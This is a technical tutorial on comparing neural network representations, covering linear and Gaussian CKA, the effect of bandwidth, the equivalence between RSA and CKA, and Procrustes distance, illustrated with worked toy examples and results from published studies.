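where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first step holds because moving a matrix from one end of a product to the other doesn't change its trace. Linear CKA is therefore

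CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

Each entry of YᵀX is the dot product of one unit's activations in Y with one unit's activations in X, which is n − 1 times their covariance. So although CKA compares similarities between inputs, we can compute it from the sum of the squared covariances over all pairs of units, one from each network, without matching units one to one. The formula also saves memory. For 10,000 images and two layers of 512 units, a kernel matrix has 100 million entries, while YᵀX has about 262,000.

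Rotating either representation or multiplying all its activations by a constant leaves the linear CKA score unchanged. These are the invariances that Kornblith and colleagues recommended. Stretching a representation along a single direction does change the score, so linear CKA is not invariant to invertible linear maps in general.

When each network has one unit, linear CKA is the squared Pearson correlation between the two units. It is 0.923 for A and B and 0.932 for A and C, so C is slightly closer to A. (The Pearson correlation between the RDMs of A and B was also 0.923, but this is a coincidence.)

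### Large components count most

Linear CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance, and a third version of the formula shows how much more. Let uᵢ be the pattern of scores that the n inputs have on the i-th principal component of X, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be the variance along that component. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for Y. Then

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²).

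The term (uᵢ · vⱼ)² is 1 if two components order and space the inputs identically, and 0 if they are unrelated. CKA compares every component of one network with every component of the other, and weights each comparison by the product of the two variances.

For example, suppose two networks have two components each, with variances 10 and 1. If their large components match and their small ones are unrelated, CKA is 100/101, or 0.99. If only the small components match, CKA is 1/101, or 0.01. CKA weights each match by the product of the two components' variances, so a matching pair with a tenth of the variance contributes a hundredth as much. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which ignores the variances, gives a mean squared correlation of 0.5 in both cases.

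To see how many components trained networks share, Kornblith and colleagues took two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. They multiplied the principal component patterns of one by the kernel matrix of the other. The two kernel matrices acted similarly on the largest components, but these were far fewer than the number of units. In the 64-unit layer before the output, the networks shared about ten dimensions, one for each CIFAR-10 category. Two such layers can therefore have a high linear CKA even if they differ in most of their dimensions.

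### What the score means for a later layer

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, interpret linear CKA through the tasks a layer could support. Give every input a target value, and let z be the list of these targets. A linear readout of X produces the outputs Xw, where w is a list of weights. Choose the weights that maximise

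z · Xw / n − (b/2) ‖w‖²,

which rewards outputs that line up with the targets and penalises large weights, with b > 0 setting the strength of the penalty. The best weights are w = Xᵀz/(nb), so the outputs are XXᵀz/(nb), or the kernel matrix applied to the targets. Doing the same for Y gives a second list of outputs.

If the targets are random, with equal variance and no correlation between the targets for different inputs, the average dot product of the two output lists is proportional to tr(XXᵀYYᵀ), and normalising it gives linear CKA. A high score therefore means that readouts from the two networks, fitted to the same random task, would tend to produce similar outputs. If the penalty applies to the size of the outputs instead of the weights, the same argument gives the mean squared correlation of CCA.

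The average is over all possible labellings of the inputs, most of which interest no one, so two networks with a high CKA can still differ on the one task a researcher cares about. Harvey and colleagues suggest fixing z in advance when there is such a task, and also give formulas for the best and worst cases over all tasks.

### Replacing the dot product with a Gaussian

Linear CKA misses relations that aren't linear. Suppose a unit in one network has activations −1, 0 and 1 for three inputs, and a unit in another has 1, 0 and 1. The second activation is the square of the first, but their covariance is zero, so their linear CKA is also zero.

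The Gaussian kernel, also called the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, measures similarity by distance:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2σ²)).

The similarity is 1 when two inputs coincide, 0.61 when they are σ apart, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.01 at 3σ. Beyond 3σ, all pairs of inputs are about equally dissimilar. The bandwidth σ therefore sets which distances count as near. In the three-input example, Gaussian CKA is 0.26 if we set σ to the median distance in each network.

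The bandwidth σ has to suit the scale of the activations. If σ stays fixed and every activation doubles, all the similarities shrink and the score changes. Kornblith and colleagues avoid this by setting σ for each representation to a fraction of the median distance between inputs in that representation. Doubling the activations then doubles both the distances and σ, which leaves their ratio and the kernel matrix unchanged. From here on, a bandwidth of 0.5 means half the median distance.

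The distances in A are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7, with a median of 3.5, so a bandwidth of 0.5 gives σ = 1.75. Network C has the same distances between different pairs, and so the same σ. In B the median is 10, halfway between 3 and 17, and σ is 5. The similarities are:

| Pair of inputs | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.849 | 0.230 | 0.000 | 0.520 | 0.003 | 0.073 |
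| Network B | 0.980 | 0.835 | 0.000 | 0.923 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Network C | 0.849 | 0.520 | 0.003 | 0.230 | 0.000 | 0.073 |

Centring these matrices and applying the CKA formula, with the ones on the diagonal included, gives 0.880 for A and B and 0.944 for A and C. C is again closer to A than B is, by a wider margin than with the linear kernel. B scores lower because its larger bandwidth makes inputs 1, 2 and 3 look almost the same, whereas A's bandwidth separates them.

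This result depends on giving each network its own bandwidth. *Time Series, Vision, and Language* (2026), which compares representations of different kinds of data, instead uses the median of the distances from both representations together. For A and B this joint median is 3.5, and setting σ to half of it, 1.75, in both networks raises their Gaussian CKA to 0.999. The value for A and C stays at 0.944, so A is now closer to B than to C. The score for A and B is high because, relative to the shared bandwidth, input 4 is far from the other three inputs in both networks, and the distances among those three are the same in both. A shared bandwidth also makes the score depend on the relative scale of the two representations, which is often arbitrary for separately trained networks. Researchers who report Gaussian CKA should therefore state the bandwidth and how they set it.

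### Very large bandwidths

As σ grows, every similarity rises towards 1. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), which analyses Gaussian similarity matrices without centring them, notes that broad global similarity then dominates the matrix. CKA still retains some information because it centres the matrices.

When the distance d between two inputs is small compared with σ, the exponential is close to the start of its power series:

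exp(−d²/(2σ²)) ≈ 1 − d²/(2σ²).

Double centring removes the constant 1. To see what it does to the rest, write the squared distance as

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = ‖xᵢ‖² + ‖xⱼ‖² − 2 xᵢ · xⱼ.

The first term is constant along each row of the matrix and the second along each column, so centring removes both. Only the dot products remain, multiplied by 1/σ², and the normalisation in CKA cancels that factor. Gaussian CKA therefore approaches linear CKA.

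Alvarez, in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, proves this and shows how quickly it happens. The next term in the series is d⁴/(8σ⁴), which is d²/(4σ²) times the size of the term we kept. The approximation is therefore worst for the two inputs that are furthest apart. Alvarez defines the eccentricity of a representation as its largest distance divided by its median distance, and uses the larger of the two networks' eccentricities. With σ in units of the median distance, the difference between Gaussian and linear CKA is at most

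C · (eccentricity / σ)²,

provided that eccentricity/σ is no more than 2. The constant C doesn't depend on the representations, but Alvarez gives no value for it, so the result describes how fast the difference shrinks and not how large it is in a given case.

The theorem needs centring, as Alvarez shows with an example of two inputs where the uncentred alignment is 0.80 with the linear kernel and 1 with the Gaussian kernel at every bandwidth. The later paper *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (Alvarez, 2026) traces the theorem to the geometry of the Gaussian kernel's features. At large bandwidths, the distances between the inputs' feature lists become proportional to the original distances. Other methods that use only these distances, including kernel principal component analysis, should therefore become linear too.

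To test the theory, Alvarez trained small fully connected networks on 12 data sets and compared their hidden layers at bandwidths σ from 1/16 to 256. The difference between Gaussian and linear CKA shrank as 1/σ², as the theorem predicts. The higher the eccentricity, the larger the bandwidth at which this pattern began (correlation 0.85). At bandwidths of 0.25 or less, Gaussian CKA differed from linear CKA by more than 20% on several classification data sets, and by more than 70% in the wider networks on one of them. On most of the regression data sets, the two differed little at any bandwidth. At bandwidths of 1 or more, the average difference stayed under 10% in all networks with two hidden layers.

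Alvarez recommends a bandwidth below the eccentricity to capture nonlinear structure. This is a loose upper limit, because a smaller bandwidth allows the two measures to differ but doesn't guarantee that they will. Eccentricity also varies a lot between representations. It usually fell as the networks got wider, since distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to become more equal. On the balloon data set, however, it rose from 14.6 with 16 units in the first hidden layer to 25.2 with 1,024, because eight unusual inputs moved further from the rest.

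### Very small bandwidths

As σ shrinks towards zero, the similarity between any two distinct inputs falls to 0, while each input's similarity to itself stays at 1. If neither network maps two inputs to exactly the same point, both kernel matrices become the identity matrix I. The plug-in HSIC is then

tr(IHIH) / (n − 1)² = tr(H) / (n − 1)² = 1 / (n − 1),

since HH = H and tr(H) = n − 1. All three HSIC values in the CKA formula are equal, so CKA is 1 whatever the networks have learned. It would be 1 even for two sets of random numbers. The score in this case reflects only the fact that every input is identical to itself.

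For networks A, B and C, the scores change with the bandwidth as follows:

| Bandwidth (multiple of the median distance) | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.891 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.880 | 0.944 |
| 1 | 0.920 | 0.971 |
| 2 | 0.923 | 0.953 |
| Linear CKA | 0.923 | 0.932 |

The score for A and C is close to 1 at a bandwidth of 0.2, even though the matrices are not the identity. At that bandwidth, inputs 1 and 2 are the only pair with a similarity above 0.02 in either network, and they are one unit apart in both. A and C differ only in that these two inputs are swapped, so the difference has almost no effect on the score. The scores also don't move steadily from one limit to the other, so a result at one bandwidth is a poor guide to the result at another.

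In wide layers the problem can begin at bandwidths that researchers use. A pair of inputs at the median distance has a similarity of 0.46 at a bandwidth of 0.8 and 0.04 at 0.4, but only 0.000004 at 0.2. If most distances in a layer are close to the median, its kernel matrix at 0.2 is nearly the identity except for a few unusually close pairs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a small bandwidth as emphasising local, nonlinear structure. That is accurate as long as the inputs include enough close neighbours to show local structure.

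### Matching the layers of trained networks

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on networks in which layers at the same depth were expected to be the most similar. They trained ten convolutional networks of the same ten-layer design on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was at the same depth. They left out the output layer, so a random guess among the remaining nine would be right about 11% of the time.

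They repeated the test on the encoders of ten Transformer networks trained to translate English into German, using representations of 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each encoder had 12 sublayers, and they took activations at four points within each sublayer. The table shows the percentage of correct matches. For the Transformers, it shows the lowest and highest of the four results. SVCCA and PWCCA are variants of CCA that try to reduce the influence of small, noisy components.

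| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 | not reported |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| Gaussian CKA, bandwidth 0.2 | 80.6 | 70.5–76.5 |
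| Gaussian CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |
| Gaussian CKA, bandwidth 0.8 | 99.3 | 80.8–95.8 |

On the convolutional networks, CKA was almost perfect and no variant of CCA did much better than guessing. Linear HSIC, which is linear CKA without the normalisation, scored 22.2%, compared with 99.3% for linear CKA. Without normalisation, a layer with large activations can look similar to every other layer, just as B looked similar to A.

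The contrast was much weaker on the Transformers, where every measure did far better than chance. CCA with squared correlations beat linear CKA at three of the four points. Gaussian CKA at a bandwidth of 0.4 beat linear CKA at all four, by up to 24.5 percentage points. So the large advantage of CKA over CCA in this test comes from small convolutional networks in 2019, and doesn't show that CKA is the better choice for language models. The test also checks only whether a measure can match layers by depth, and a measure that does this can still miss differences that affect what the networks do.

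A bandwidth of 0.2 gave the worst results of any version of CKA on the convolutional networks, and at three of the four points in the Transformers. This is possibly because its kernel matrices were close to the identity, which would push the scores for all pairs of layers towards 1 and make the pairs hard to tell apart. Kornblith and colleagues don't test this explanation. They found that linear and Gaussian kernels gave similar results in most experiments, and used the linear kernel by default.

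### When the two kernels disagree

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compared linear and Gaussian CKA on 64 vision models. Gaussian CKA gave a pattern of similarities between models close to that of linear CKA with a bandwidth of 0.4, but a clearly different one with a bandwidth of 0.2. The paper concluded that a bandwidth of 0.4 still partly captures global structure, and used 0.2 to measure local structure. Most versions of CKA gave stable values with 10,000 images, but the version with a bandwidth of 0.2 needed 30,000 and even then varied slightly more.

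The kernels also led to different conclusions on some points. Ciernik and colleagues asked how well the similarities between models on one set of images predict their similarities on another. With linear CKA, the similarities were more consistent among models trained on ImageNet-1k (1,000 categories) than among models trained on ImageNet-21k (more than 21,000). With Gaussian CKA at 0.2, the order reversed. They suggest that telling apart so many narrow categories requires fine detail, which affects the distances between close neighbours more than the overall arrangement. Their main finding, that a model's training objective affects this consistency more than its architecture or size does, held with both kernels.

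A Gaussian kernel doesn't necessarily make CKA better at tracking differences in what networks output. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) compared CKA scores, computed with and without a Gaussian kernel, to differences in the outputs of vision models. The correlations were weak for both versions, at most 0.37, and neither version's were consistently stronger.

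## When do correlating dissimilarity matrices and aligning kernels give the same answer?

Although Spearman's rho and CKA disagree about networks A, B and C, RSA and CKA start from almost the same tables. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that double-centring the dissimilarity matrices and comparing them by cosine similarity turns RSA into CKA. Many researchers had regarded the methods as distinct, partly because neuroscientists mostly used RSA, machine-learning researchers mostly used CKA, and the two groups seldom cited each other.

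### The proposition and its proof

Take a kernel matrix K for the first network and define the dissimilarity between inputs i and j as

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.

This is the squared distance between the two inputs' feature lists. The matrix E contains the same distances for the second network, computed from its kernel matrix L. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that the cosine similarity of HDH and HEH equals CKA(K, L), where H is the centring matrix from the previous section.

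The proof takes a few lines. Let v be the column of diagonal entries of K, and let 1 again be a column of ones. Then

D = v1ᵀ + 1vᵀ − 2K.

Double centring removes the first two terms, as it did with the squared lengths in the large-bandwidth argument, because H1 = 0 and 1ᵀH = 0. What remains is

HDH = −2HKH,

and likewise HEH = −2HLH. In the cosine similarity, the two factors of −2 multiply the numerator by 4. They also multiply the denominator by 4, so they cancel and leave CKA.

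Network A provides a check. Its squared distances from input 1 are 0, 1, 9 and 49, with a mean of 14.75. The mean squared distance from input 2 is 10.25, and the mean of the whole matrix is 14.38. Centring the entry for inputs 1 and 2 gives 1 − 14.75 − 10.25 + 14.38 = −9.62, which is −2 times the corresponding entry in A's centred kernel matrix, 4.81.

RSA normally leaves out the diagonal of an RDM, which is all zeros. Centring replaces those zeros with other numbers, and CKA includes them. A researcher who centres the squared RDMs of A and B but compares only the entries above the diagonal therefore gets 0.873 instead of the linear CKA of 0.923.

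With the linear kernel, D is the table of squared Euclidean distances, so linear CKA is RSA with these distances, double centring and cosine similarity. The proposition also covers correlation distance, which many neuroscientists use. If the kernel is the Pearson correlation r between two inputs' activations, every input has a similarity of 1 to itself, so D = 2 − 2r. This is twice the correlation distance, and the factor of 2 cancels in the cosine similarity.

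### Earlier forms of the result

Williams notes that mathematicians had already published essentially the same result while studying how to test whether two random quantities are independent. Statisticians used distance covariance, which Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov introduced in 2007 and which is computed from plain Euclidean distances, while machine-learning researchers used HSIC, which is computed from kernels. The two measures looked alike, but a first attempt to connect them in 2009 failed.

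Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, proved that distance covariance is four times HSIC when the kernel and the distance are related by the formula for D above. They likewise substitute the formula for each distance, and the terms that depend on only one of the two points vanish. The 4 is again the product of two factors of −2.

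Their theorem needs a distance that equals the squared distance between some set of feature lists. Plain Euclidean distance qualifies, as does Euclidean distance raised to any power above 0 and up to 2. The kernel for plain Euclidean distance is

k(x, x′) = ½ (‖x‖ + ‖x′‖ − ‖x − x′‖).

CKA with this kernel is the square of distance correlation, the normalised form of distance covariance. Distance correlation therefore belongs to the same family as RSA and CKA, although *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, lists it separately.

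The linear case has a longer history, because statisticians knew linear CKA as the RV coefficient. *A Distance-Based Test of Association Between Paired Heterogeneous Genomic Data* (2013) showed that this coefficient can be computed from Euclidean distance matrices alone, and extended it to other kinds of distance. In the RSA literature, Diedrichsen and colleagues obtained linear CKA in 2020 by whitening the distances, four years before Williams obtained it by centring them.

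### A Gaussian kernel as a saturating distance

With a Gaussian kernel, each input has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the formula for D becomes

D = 2 − 2k = 2 − 2 exp(−d²/(2σ²)),

where d is the Euclidean distance. Gaussian CKA is therefore centred RSA on distances that have passed through this curve. The curve starts flat, is steepest at d = σ and levels off at 2. Differences among very small distances and among very large ones therefore hardly affect the score.

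Williams points out that a recent extension of RSA uses a similar curve. *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2023) proposed topological RSA, which puts less weight on exact distances than on which inputs are neighbours. A researcher chooses a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u. Distances below l become 0, distances above u become 1, and those in between are scaled linearly from 0 to 1.

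They flattened very small distances because these may be mostly measurement noise, and very large ones because they may carry little information about function. Once a brain area separates two stimuli almost perfectly, moving them further apart barely improves the separation. Placing related things together also constrains a representation more than keeping unrelated things apart, since there are many directions away from a point.

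One of their illustrations uses 40 imagined stimuli arranged along a figure eight. A small shift where the curve crosses itself removes the crossing and turns two loops into one. This barely changes the ordinary RDM, because few distances change by much, but it clearly changes the thresholded matrix.

Williams claims only that Gaussian CKA is equivalent to "a form of" topological RSA with centring. The qualification is necessary because Lin and Kriegeskorte don't centre their matrices, and they replace the distances with ranks before applying the thresholds. Their straight-line curve also need not correspond to any kernel. For example, if three inputs lie on a line at positions 0, l and 2l, the transformed distance between neighbours is 0. A kernel would therefore have to give all three inputs the same feature list, but the transformed distance from the first to the third is above 0. The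 Gaussian curve avoids this problem because it comes from a kernel.

Lin and Kriegeskorte tested whether flattening the distances helps to identify brain regions. Using fMRI recordings of 24 people viewing 62 images, they tried to identify each of eight regions in one person from the average matrices of the other 23. The best thresholds were at the 40th and 65th percentiles of the distances, which discards most of the variation among small and large distances, but other settings did about equally well. Thresholds that emphasised topology did not differ significantly from those that preserved the geometry (p = 0.434). Thresholds that kept only the closest neighbours did significantly worse than both.

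Lin and Kriegeskorte found much the same when the task was to recognise layers in ten convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. With little added noise, flattening the distances made no significant difference. With more noise, the matrices that preserved the geometry did better, and keeping only close neighbours could again be harmful. They therefore don't recommend replacing geometric measures with topological ones in general. Their results fit the layer-matching test by Kornblith and colleagues, in which the smallest Gaussian bandwidth was usually the worst setting for CKA.

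### What centring does to the score

Without centring, cosine similarity between RDMs has a minimum above zero. Williams gives an example with three inputs in which linear CKA is 0 but the uncentred cosine is about 1/3, and states that no arrangement of three points in a plane gives a lower uncentred score.

The two one-unit networks from the previous section, with activations (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1), have the same scores:

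| Pair of inputs | 1–2 | 1–3 | 2–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, first network | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Squared distance, second network | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The dot product of the two lists is 2 and their lengths are √18 and √2, so the cosine is 2/6 = 1/3, while linear CKA is still 0.

To see why 1/3 is the minimum, let d and e be the two lists of squared distances, with sums s and t. The sum of the products of the centred entries can't be negative, for the same reason that CKA can't. For three inputs, this becomes d · e ≥ st/6. Heron's formula for the area of a triangle implies that the length of d is at most s/√2 and the length of e is at most t/√2. The cosine between d and e is therefore at least (st/6)/(st/2) = 1/3.

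This minimum applies only to three inputs. With 50 inputs, suppose one network maps input 1 to one point and all the others to a second point, and another network does the same with input 2. The only pair that both networks separate is 1–2, so the uncentred cosine is 1/49, or about 0.02. Representations this degenerate are unlikely in practice, and the cosine is normally much higher when all the distances are positive.

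Williams says the CKA of 0 in the three-input example correctly indicates that the responses are maximally dissimilar. This is true for linear relations, but linear CKA is also 0 for the two one-unit networks, whose Gaussian CKA was 0.26.

### Why subtracting one mean is different

Pearson correlation between squared distances can differ from CKA, even though both subtract a mean. In the three-input example, the pair that is furthest apart in the first network is the closest in the second. The Pearson correlation is −1, indicating a complete reversal, whereas CKA is never negative.

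Pearson correlation subtracts the mean from every distance, which leaves only zeros if all the distances are equal. Double centring also includes the zeros on the matrix's diagonal, so equal distances do not produce a zero matrix. When all the distances equal 1, the centred matrix is −H. A network that places all four inputs equally far apart therefore still has a linear CKA of 0.577 with A.

A list of squared distances has three parts. The first is its overall level. The second records how far each input lies, on average, from all the others, and the third is whatever the first two leave unexplained. Cosine similarity gives the three parts equal weight, and Pearson correlation drops the first. The calculations by Diedrichsen and colleagues imply that linear CKA keeps all three but multiplies the contribution of the first by 1/n and that of the second by 2/n, relative to the third. For network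 A, the parts make up the following shares of the squared length of the list:

| Part of A's squared distances | Cosine | Pearson | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall level | 54% | 0% | 33% |
| Average distance of each input from the others | 37% | 81% | 45% |
| Remainder | 9% | 19% | 22% |

With Pearson correlation, two networks can get a high similarity score mainly because the same few inputs are outliers in both. CKA reduces the influence of these outliers but doesn't remove it.

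Double centring changes these weights, but Alvarez proves that the centred kernel matrix gives exactly the same distances between inputs as the original. We can recover the whole RDM by putting the centred matrix's entries into the formula for D, because the diagonal still contains the average distances that centring removes from the rows.

### Why the result stops short of Spearman's rho

Williams sets rank correlations aside as difficult to analyse mathematically, so the proposition does not cover RSA with Spearman's rho. Adding a centring step wouldn't make rho agree with CKA either, because centring changes the order of the distances. In network A, for example, inputs 3 and 4 are the fourth closest of the six pairs before double centring and the second closest after it.

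A Gaussian kernel transforms a distance d into 2 − 2 exp(−d²/(2σ²)), which strictly increases with d ≥ 0 for any bandwidth σ. Like squaring, this preserves the rank order of the distances, including ties. Rho is therefore the same for plain, squared and Gaussian distances, even if the two networks have different bandwidths.

The next table shows this for A, B and C. Each cell gives the score for A and B, followed by the score for A and C. The Gaussian distances use a bandwidth of 0.5.

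| Comparison of the RDMs | Euclidean | Squared Euclidean | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.961 / 0.983 | 0.959 / 0.952 | 0.923 / 0.977 |
| Pearson | 0.923 / 0.925 | 0.915 / 0.895 | 0.864 / 0.855 |
| Cosine after double centring | 0.931 / 0.974 | 0.923 / 0.932 | 0.880 / 0.944 |
| Spearman's rho | 1 / 0.886 | 1 / 0.886 | 1 / 0.886 |

All three measures in the third row (squared distance correlation, linear CKA and Gaussian CKA) put C closer to A than B. With squared distances, the plain cosine and Pearson correlation both put B closer, so centring alone reverses the order. The last row is the same in every column.

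The choice of kernel and bandwidth therefore matters for CKA but not for rank-based RSA on Euclidean distances. Researchers using RSA don't have to choose a bandwidth, but they also can't use one to make rho concentrate on close neighbours. Lin and Kriegeskorte get around this by ranking the distances first, then flattening the ranks below a lower threshold and above an upper one. They compare the resulting values directly, so the thresholds still have an effect.

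Rounding can break the invariance. When two inputs are more than about 8.7σ apart, double-precision arithmetic rounds 2 − 2k to exactly 2, so all such pairs are tied. If σ is 0.2 times the median distance, this happens beyond about 1.7 times the median distance. Ranking the original distances avoids the problem.

### What the two fields can share

Because centred RSA and CKA are the same measure, results about one apply to the other. Williams mentions bounds by Cortes and colleagues on how many inputs are needed to estimate CKA accurately, and these bounds also apply to centred RSA. *Centered Kernel Distance* uses this equivalence to extend its own error bounds to a form of RSA.

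CKA can in turn use the statistical methods that neuroscientists developed for RSA. For noisy recordings, Diedrichsen and colleagues replace the centred kernel matrix with an average of HXₐXᵦᵀH over pairs of different measurement runs a and b, which removes the bias from noise just as cross-validated distances do. They also recommend comparing every score with the score of a null model in which all inputs are equally far apart, because whitened cosine scores are often close to 1 for most models. The same advice suits linear CKA, where the null score for network A is the 0.577 above.

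Williams leaves open whether researchers should always centre their RDMs. Centring lets scores range from 0 to 1, while uncentred scores have a higher minimum that depends on the number of inputs. But centring followed by cosine similarity can't show that two geometries are opposed, which a correlation between RDMs can. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) mentions this limit of CKA after using it to recheck results from RSA with Pearson correlation. The two measures correlated at 0.91 across regions of the cortex, so the choice made little difference to the overall pattern. However, CKA gave relatively higher scores in the lateral occipitotemporal cortex and lower ones in early visual areas, which the study attributes to the weight CKA gives to dominant components.

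Centring also does not remove every arbitrary influence on a score. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) analyses a four-neuron representation that contains an arbitrary angle. Two versions that differ only in this angle can have a kernel alignment of 0.82 instead of 1, with or without centring.

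## How does Procrustes distance differ from the matrix-based measures?

RSA and CKA compare tables of relations between inputs, so they don't need to align the units of one network with those of the other. Procrustes distance aligns the two representations by rotating one as a whole until its points are as close as possible to the corresponding points of the other, then measures the remaining distance.

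### Finding the best rotation

Take two representations X and Y with the same number of units, and subtract the column means from both. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises

‖X − YQ‖²,

the sum of the squared distances between each input's position in X and its rotated position in Y. Multiplying out gives

‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(XᵀYQ),

because a rotation doesn't change the size of Y. Only the last term depends on Q, so we need the Q that makes tr(XᵀYQ) as large as possible.

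Peter Schönemann published the solution in 1966, and Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, give a short proof. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal. The diagonal entries s₁, s₂, … are the singular values, and none of them is negative. If we decompose XᵀY in this way and move U to the other end of the trace, we get

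tr(USVᵀQ) = tr(S VᵀQU) = Σ sᵢzᵢᵢ,

where zᵢᵢ are the diagonal entries of Z = VᵀQU. Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when Z is the identity matrix, which means that Q = VUᵀ. Its value is then the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, known as the nuclear norm and written ‖XᵀY‖∗. The squared Procrustes distance is

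d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗.

The best Q must be allowed to include a reflection, because swapping two units is a reflection and the order of the units is arbitrary.

### Scale, width and image layers

The distance in this form depends on the size of the activations. For networks A and C the squared distance is 2, but for A and B it is 126.75, mostly because B's points are more spread out. To remove the effect of scale, we divide each centred representation by its norm, which gives

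d² = 2 − 2s, where s = ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ · ‖Y‖).

The normalised Procrustes similarity s lies between 0 and 1, so d² lies between 0 and 2. An angular version, arccos(s), is the angle left between the two representations after the best rotation. The normalised distance and the angle depend only on s, so they rank pairs of networks in the same order, but the unscaled distance can rank them differently.

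If Y has fewer units than X, we can add columns of zeros to Y until the widths match. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, point out that this padding is unnecessary, because the nuclear norm is defined for rectangular matrices and columns of zeros don't change it.

In a flattened convolutional layer, the best rotation can mix positions as well as channels, so the distance doesn't detect scrambling of the image. Williams and colleagues instead let the rotation mix only the channels, and allowed the image as a whole to shift. The best shifts were usually close to zero, so they left out the shifts and gave each position its own row. This also greatly reduces the computation. A layer with 128 channels at 32 × 32 positions has 131,072 flattened units, so XᵀY would have about 17 billion entries. With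 only the channels as columns, XᵀY has 16,384 entries.

### When a dissimilarity is a true distance

A metric is a dissimilarity that is zero only between representations we count as equivalent and is the same in both directions. It also obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from X to Y is never longer than the distance through a third representation. Linear regression isn't symmetric, because predicting X from Y gives a different score from predicting Y from X. RSA and CKA are symmetric, but subtracting their scores from 1 doesn't give a metric.

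Williams and colleagues wanted a metric because they were comparing thousands of networks at once, and many standard methods rely on the triangle inequality. For example, a clustering method may group two networks because both are close to a third, and the triangle inequality guarantees that the two can't be far from each other.

Three small networks show how the guarantee can fail. Each has one unit and receives three inputs:

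| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network D | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Network E | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Network F | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The next table compares the direct distance from D to F with the route through E.

| Dissimilarity | D to E | E to F | D to F through E | D to F directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − Spearman's rho | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1 − linear CKA | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
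| Squared Procrustes distance | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| arccos of linear CKA | 41.4° | 41.4° | 82.8° | 75.5° |
| arccos of Procrustes similarity | 30° | 30° | 60° | 60° |

The top three rows violate the triangle inequality and the bottom three obey it. Squared Procrustes distance is therefore not a metric, but its square root is.

Procrustes distance satisfies the triangle inequality. To show this, we can rotate Y to fit a third representation Z as closely as possible, then apply the rotation that best fits Z to X. The combined rotation is one way of fitting Y to X, and by the ordinary triangle inequality, the distance it leaves is at most the sum of the two separate distances. The best rotation of Y onto X does at least as well. The same argument works for any set of distance-preserving transformations if combining or undoing them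 always gives another transformation in the set. Allowing only reorderings of units therefore also gives a metric, which is stricter than Procrustes distance.

CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centred kernel matrices, so its arccosine is that angle. The angle is the length of the shortest arc between two points on a sphere, so a detour through a third point can't be shorter. The same fix works for Spearman's rho, which is the cosine of the angle between two centred lists of ranks. However, the angle from Spearman's rho is zero whenever the distances in two networks have the same order, as they do in A and B.

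Taking the arccosine never changes which of two networks is closer to a third, so it makes no difference to a simple ranking. It can matter for clustering. Williams and colleagues tested this on recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain during a film clip, and on image classifiers from NAS-Bench-101, a database of 423,624 network designs. Using 1 − s without the arccosine, they found violations in 17 of the 1,128 pairs of brain regions and in 10,128 of 100,000 pairs of networks. For Spearman's rho, 14 pairs of brain regions had violations. Clustering the regions with 1 − s and with arccos(s) produced trees that were about 85% similar, so even rare violations can accompany a noticeably different result. (The arccosine also stretches small distances relative to large ones, so the violations may not explain the whole difference.)

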